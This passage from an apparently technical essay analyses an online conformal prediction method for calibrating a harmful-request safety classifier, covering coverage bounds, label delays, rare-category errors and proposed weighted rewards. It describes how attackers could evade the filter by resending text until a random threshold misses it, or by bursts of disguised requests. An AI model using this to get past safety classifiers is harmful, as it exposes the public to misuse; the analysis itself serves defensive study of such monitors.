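| 105 million (15 weeks) | 0.21% | 223,000 | 1 point |

An operator can raise β to make up for the shortfall, but β cannot exceed 1, so no setting guarantees more than 75% coverage on the shortest stream. Guaranteeing 95% coverage over one day would require β = 0.997. The penalty for returning every label is then only 0.3%, so the method will return very wide sets to avoid rare errors.

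These figures are averages over the method's random choices. Skalse and colleagues also bound the shortfall for a single run. With 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most about 13 points over one day and 2.7 points over 15 weeks. For the 6,404 prompts, the result is below zero, so it provides no guarantee.

Slow reviewers weaken the bound further. If labels can arrive up to *n* requests late, Skalse and colleagues suggest running *n* copies of the method in rotation, which multiplies the possible shortfall by *n*<sup>1/3</sup>. In the invented service, a delay of 15 minutes is about 10,400 requests, so the one-point shortfall over 15 weeks becomes about 22 points. A one-day delay makes it 100 points. The scheme would work better with a stronger model that labels requests within seconds than with a human review team that has a queue.

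### Errors on rare categories and errors in bursts

The reward treats every label alike, so the method can settle on a threshold that misses all harmful requests. Suppose the threshold 0 covers 96% of benign requests and no harmful ones, as in the earlier example of marginal coverage. With β = 0.75, its average reward is 0.95. If a threshold of 0.5 always includes the true label, its average reward is only 0.875, because the penalty for its width outweighs the gain on the 1% of requests that are harmful. OCPQ would therefore come to favour the threshold 0.

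Skalse and colleagues report only overall coverage on the WildGuardMix test, so we can't tell whether this happened there. The classifier's scores suggest that coverage was uneven. Its accuracy over all test prompts was 69%, but its F1 score averaged equally over the 14 labels was only 0.39, so it must have done badly on several of them.

Errors can also come in bursts. Adaptive conformal inference limits these bursts when every label arrives. Starting from a working level of 0.1, 23 errors in a row push the level below zero, and the next prediction set contains every possible label. OCPQ reacts more slowly. If a group sends 1,000 disguised requests in an hour, the hypothetical service labels about ten of them at its 1% rate. If the threshold in use fails on all ten, its weight falls by only about 17% relative to a threshold that always succeeds with almost no penalty. The service could miss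 nearly all 1,000 requests, and its coverage for the day would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extends adaptive conformal inference to limit errors over short periods. Under a smoothness assumption, it bounds how far coverage can drift from the target, even when the size of the shift isn't known in advance. The method still needs true labels to update, so it doesn't help with requests that nobody labels.

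### Attackers who react to decisions

Skalse and colleagues assume that the whole stream of requests is fixed before the method starts. The attacker may know the classifier, the algorithm and the target, and may choose the worst possible stream. But the attacker can't change the next request in response to a refusal, although real attackers do this.

The coverage bound may well hold against such attackers too, although Skalse and colleagues prove it only for fixed streams. The bound compares the method with the threshold 1, which gets a reward of β on every request, whatever the attacker sends. The estimated rewards also stay correct on average, as long as the attacker can't predict which requests the service will send for labelling. The rest of the coverage proof seems to apply unchanged.

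But a bound on the average gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. OCPQ draws a new threshold for each request, so sending the same text again can give a different set. If 10% of draws produce a set without the harmful label, and the service answers those requests, an attacker who repeats the text has a 52% chance of an answer within seven tries and 90% within 22. With a fixed threshold, repeating the text doesn't help the attacker. The operator could reduce this problem by reusing one random number for all requests from the same account. On a fixed stream this doesn't change the expected coverage, because the scores depend only on the labelled requests, not on the thresholds drawn. Reusing the number doesn't stop an attacker who opens new accounts or rewrites the text until it gets through.

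### Adding miss weights to the reward

Skalse and colleagues' regret bound holds for any reward between 0 and 1, as long as the reward is 0 for labelled requests. Their coverage bound also requires a reward of 0 for an error and at least β for a correct set. The following construction, which is untested, uses a reward that meets these conditions and gives misses unequal weights.

The simplest change is to multiply each reward by the weight *w*(*y*) of the true label, scaled so that the largest weight is 1. The earlier weights of 1 for benign, 20 for fraud and intrusion, and 100 for biological weapons become 0.01, 0.2 and 1. The regret bound still holds, but the coverage proof needs checking, because the reward for a correct set on a benign request is now at most 0.01, well below β. The threshold 1 gives a reward of β × *w*(*y*) on each request, so the same argument bounds weighted coverage,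 in which each request counts in proportion to its weight. The shortfall in weighted coverage is the regret divided by the total weight instead of by *T*. The average weight is only 0.012, so the shortfall is 83 times as large, and a shortfall of one percentage point over 15 weeks would become 83 points.

This bound is loose because the regret proof allows for every request having the largest weight. A better version works with losses. An error costs *w*(*y*), and a correct set costs *w*(*y*) × *m*(1 − β). The part of the proof to redo is the third term of the regret bound, which depends on the squares of the estimated rewards. With losses, those squares shrink with the weights. If the operator tunes the learning rate to the weights and doesn't count labelled requests as errors, the shortfall in weighted coverage becomes

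√(2 × ln *M* × *r*/*L*),

where *L* is the expected number of labelled requests and *r* is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. For the weights above, *r* is about 4. With 32 thresholds and 10,000 labels a day, the shortfall is about 5 points.

As with conformal risk control, a weight of 100 is too low to protect against missed requests about biological weapons. Giving each of the four categories a quarter of the total weight raises *r* to about 650. Reducing the shortfall to 5 points then takes labels on about 1.8 million randomly sampled requests, of which about 180 would concern biological weapons.

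The operator could reduce that number by labelling suspicious requests more often. Skalse and colleagues show that the labelling probability can vary between requests if the update divides by it. They also prove that a constant rate gives the best bound for a given number of labels, but their proof weights all requests equally. With unequal weights, a request adds noise in proportion to its squared weight divided by its labelling probability. Requests about biological weapons that the classifier scores as harmless would then add the most noise, because they have the largest weight and the lowest chance of being labelled.
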